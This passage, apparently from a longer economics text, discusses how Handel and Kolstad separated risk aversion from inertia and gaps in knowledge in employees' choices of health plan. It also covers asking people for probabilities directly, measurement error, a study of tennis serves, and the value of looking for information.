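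If a family took the high-deductible plan, the firm put $3,750 into a savings account for them. The family then paid the first $3,750 of its medical bills and 10% of the rest, up to a total of $6,250. Compared with the full-coverage plan, they could gain up to $3,750 or lose up to $2,500, before any tax savings. Between 35% and 73% of employees would have done better with the high-deductible plan in 2011, depending on how much they added to the account themselves, but only 11% had it.

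An observer who assumes that employees understood the plans has to conclude that they were very risk-averse. To check this, Handel and Kolstad linked the choices and medical bills of 1,661 employees to their answers in a survey about the plans. In their model, a person left with an amount of money x has utility −exp(−γx)/γ, where a larger γ means more risk aversion. Each gap in the person's knowledge raises or lowers x under the high-deductible plan by a fixed sum, which Handel and Kolstad estimate.

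The table expresses the average γ as a bet with an even chance of winning $1,000 or losing some other amount. It gives the largest loss the employee would accept. Someone who didn't mind risk would accept a loss of up to $1,000.

| What the model includes besides medical risk | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | $367 |
| Inertia (staying in the same plan by default) | $813 |
| Inertia, knowledge and expected hassle | $920 |
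| Knowledge and expected hassle, without inertia | $914 |

Most of the apparent risk aversion disappears. Inertia alone accounts for much of it. Handel and Kolstad estimated inertia by comparing existing employees with new ones, who had no old plan to stay in. The further step from $813 to $920 cuts γ by more than 60%, though it looks small. These figures come from the 2013 working paper. The abstract of the published 2015 version also reports a meaningful effect on estimated risk preferences.

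The correction matters when someone else makes the choice. In 2013 the firm dropped the full-coverage plan and moved everyone to the other plan. Under the full model, the extra risk is equivalent to an average loss of $62 per person. The estimate is $148 under the model with inertia but no survey answers, and $511 under the model with neither. A false belief that the new plan has fewer doctors no longer matters once the person is in it, as in the example of the assistant that can see the bridge is open.

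### "Not sure" and wrong answers

Handel and Kolstad coded "not sure" separately from wrong answers, so theirs is one of the few field studies where we can compare the two. The clearest case is the question about which plan gave access to more doctors and services.

| Answer | Share of employees | Share of them in the high-deductible plan | Estimated effect on that plan's value |
|---|---|---|---|
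| The same (correct) | 35% | 23% | None, by definition |
| Not sure | 47% | 17% | −$202 |
| More in the full-coverage plan | 12% | 6% | −$2,363 |

People who wrongly believed that the high-deductible plan had fewer doctors avoided it much more than people who were unsure. Assuming the wrong group was certain and everyone chose by expected value, the unsure group behaved as if the probability of fewer doctors was only 0.09. The figure is 0.22 in a model that includes this knowledge gap but not the other gaps.

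The remaining 6% thought the high-deductible plan had more doctors. That belief should have made the plan more attractive, yet the model estimates that they valued it $594 less than people who knew the truth did. Their answers may reflect something besides beliefs, such as how much attention they paid to the plans.

The pattern was different for questions about the deductible and other costs. A "not sure" answer lowered the estimated value of the plan by $467 and a wrong answer raised it by $98, but neither effect was clearly different from zero. This may be because the model groups people who overestimated the costs with people who underestimated them, so their mistakes may cancel out.

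A wrong answer on a multiple-choice survey may be a guess, so it doesn't show that someone is certain. Handel and Kolstad asked about confidence only once, after employees had estimated their family's medical spending in the previous year. Only 37% chose the right range, but 80% said they were very or somewhat confident, so some were evidently both confident and wrong. The model of the employees' choices doesn't use these confidence ratings.

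Another measure mixes a preference, the dislike of paperwork, with a belief about how many hours the paperwork will take. People who strongly disliked paperwork valued the high-deductible plan at $139 less for each hour they expected to spend on paperwork. Among people in the full-coverage plan, 29% expected the high-deductible plan to take more than 20 hours, compared with 6% to 8% of the people who had it. Some of that difference may be a mistake, and some may reflect who chose each plan.

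### What knowledge has to do with taste

To separate risk aversion from ignorance, Handel and Kolstad assume that the two are unrelated among people of the same age, sex and income. They acknowledge that this assumption could fail in either direction. Cautious people may study their options more carefully, or people who are good at finding information may be more comfortable with risk. In either case, the model will attribute part of a difference in taste to knowledge.

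Preferences may also affect what people know. Someone who was always going to keep the full-coverage plan had little reason to learn the other plan's deductible. The survey was conducted a few months after people chose, so some may also have learned about their plan or justified their choice afterward. Handel and Kolstad found that new members of the high-deductible plan knew about as much as existing members, which suggests that experience with the plan made little difference. But the new members may still have learned about the plan because they were already interested in it.

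One estimate suggests that the knowledge measures capture more than knowledge. In a simpler version of the model, the least informed quarter of employees valued the high-deductible plan at $6,803 less than the best informed quarter did. That is more than the difference between a family's best and worst results under the plan, before tax savings. Some employees overestimated how much they could lose, but a gap this large probably also reflects differences in taste.

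### Asking for probabilities

Survey questions about facts measure whether someone is right, but not how likely they think each possibility is. The economist Charles Manski argued in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that researchers should ask for those probabilities directly, instead of assuming what people expect.

The traveller's log-odds of taking the bridge are 10p − w, so if they tell us p, we can work out w, the value of the road to them.

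A second question can be used in place of yesterday's log to separate doubt from a confident belief in chance. We could ask, "If you found the bridge closed today, how likely would it be to open tomorrow?" A traveller who thinks the bridge is either always open or always closed should say 0, while one who is sure that the keeper flips a coin each day should still say 0.5.

Errors in the answers also bias the inferred preferences, even if they are random. Suppose that many travellers value an open bridge at 10 and the road at 6, and that their true probabilities average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their reported probabilities contain an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If we fit a straight line to their log-odds using the reported probabilities, its slope will be

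10 × 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.1²) = 8

We would infer that the bridge is worth 8 and the road 5. Asking each person twice would help us estimate the size of the error and correct for it, as long as they don't simply repeat their first answer.

What people say may also differ systematically from what they act on, as with survey respondents who claim to be certain. In *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve*, Sandholtz, Hanson and colleagues (2026) asked eight college players to point out the best places to aim their serves. An assistant marked each spot with tape, and the players then hit 567 serves at the marks. The researchers compared the marks with the center of where each player's serves landed and with the best target given that player's accuracy.

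In 57 of 64 comparisons, the marked target was closer to the lines than the center of the serves. The serves were also much closer to the best target than the marks were. An observer who relied on the marks would conclude that these players badly overestimated their accuracy, but their serves suggest a smaller mistake. The players may have adjusted their aim without realizing it, or they may have tended to miss on the safe side.

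### Who looks for information

Neither the serving records nor the insurance data show directly whether people tried to find out more before choosing. A serve in an unusual direction could be an experiment or an attempt to surprise the receiver. In the insurance survey, 47% of employees were unsure which plan had more doctors, even though the employer had emphasized that there was no difference.

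For some of them, checking should have been worthwhile. Suppose an employee expects to save $1,000 with the high-deductible plan if it has the same doctors and to be $3,000 worse off if it doesn't, and thinks the two cases are equally likely. Without checking, they should keep full coverage. Checking first is worth 0.5 × $1,000, or $500, and would probably take a few minutes. An employee who didn't check may have expected to save much less, may have disliked dealing with insurance, or may not have thought about switching at all.

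An employer could learn more by recording which pages of the benefits website people open before they choose, and by asking them beforehand how likely they think it is that the plans have the same doctors. An employee who says 50% and never checks is unsure, while one who says 0% and never checks may be confidently mistaken. Both could look risk-averse from their choice of plan alone.
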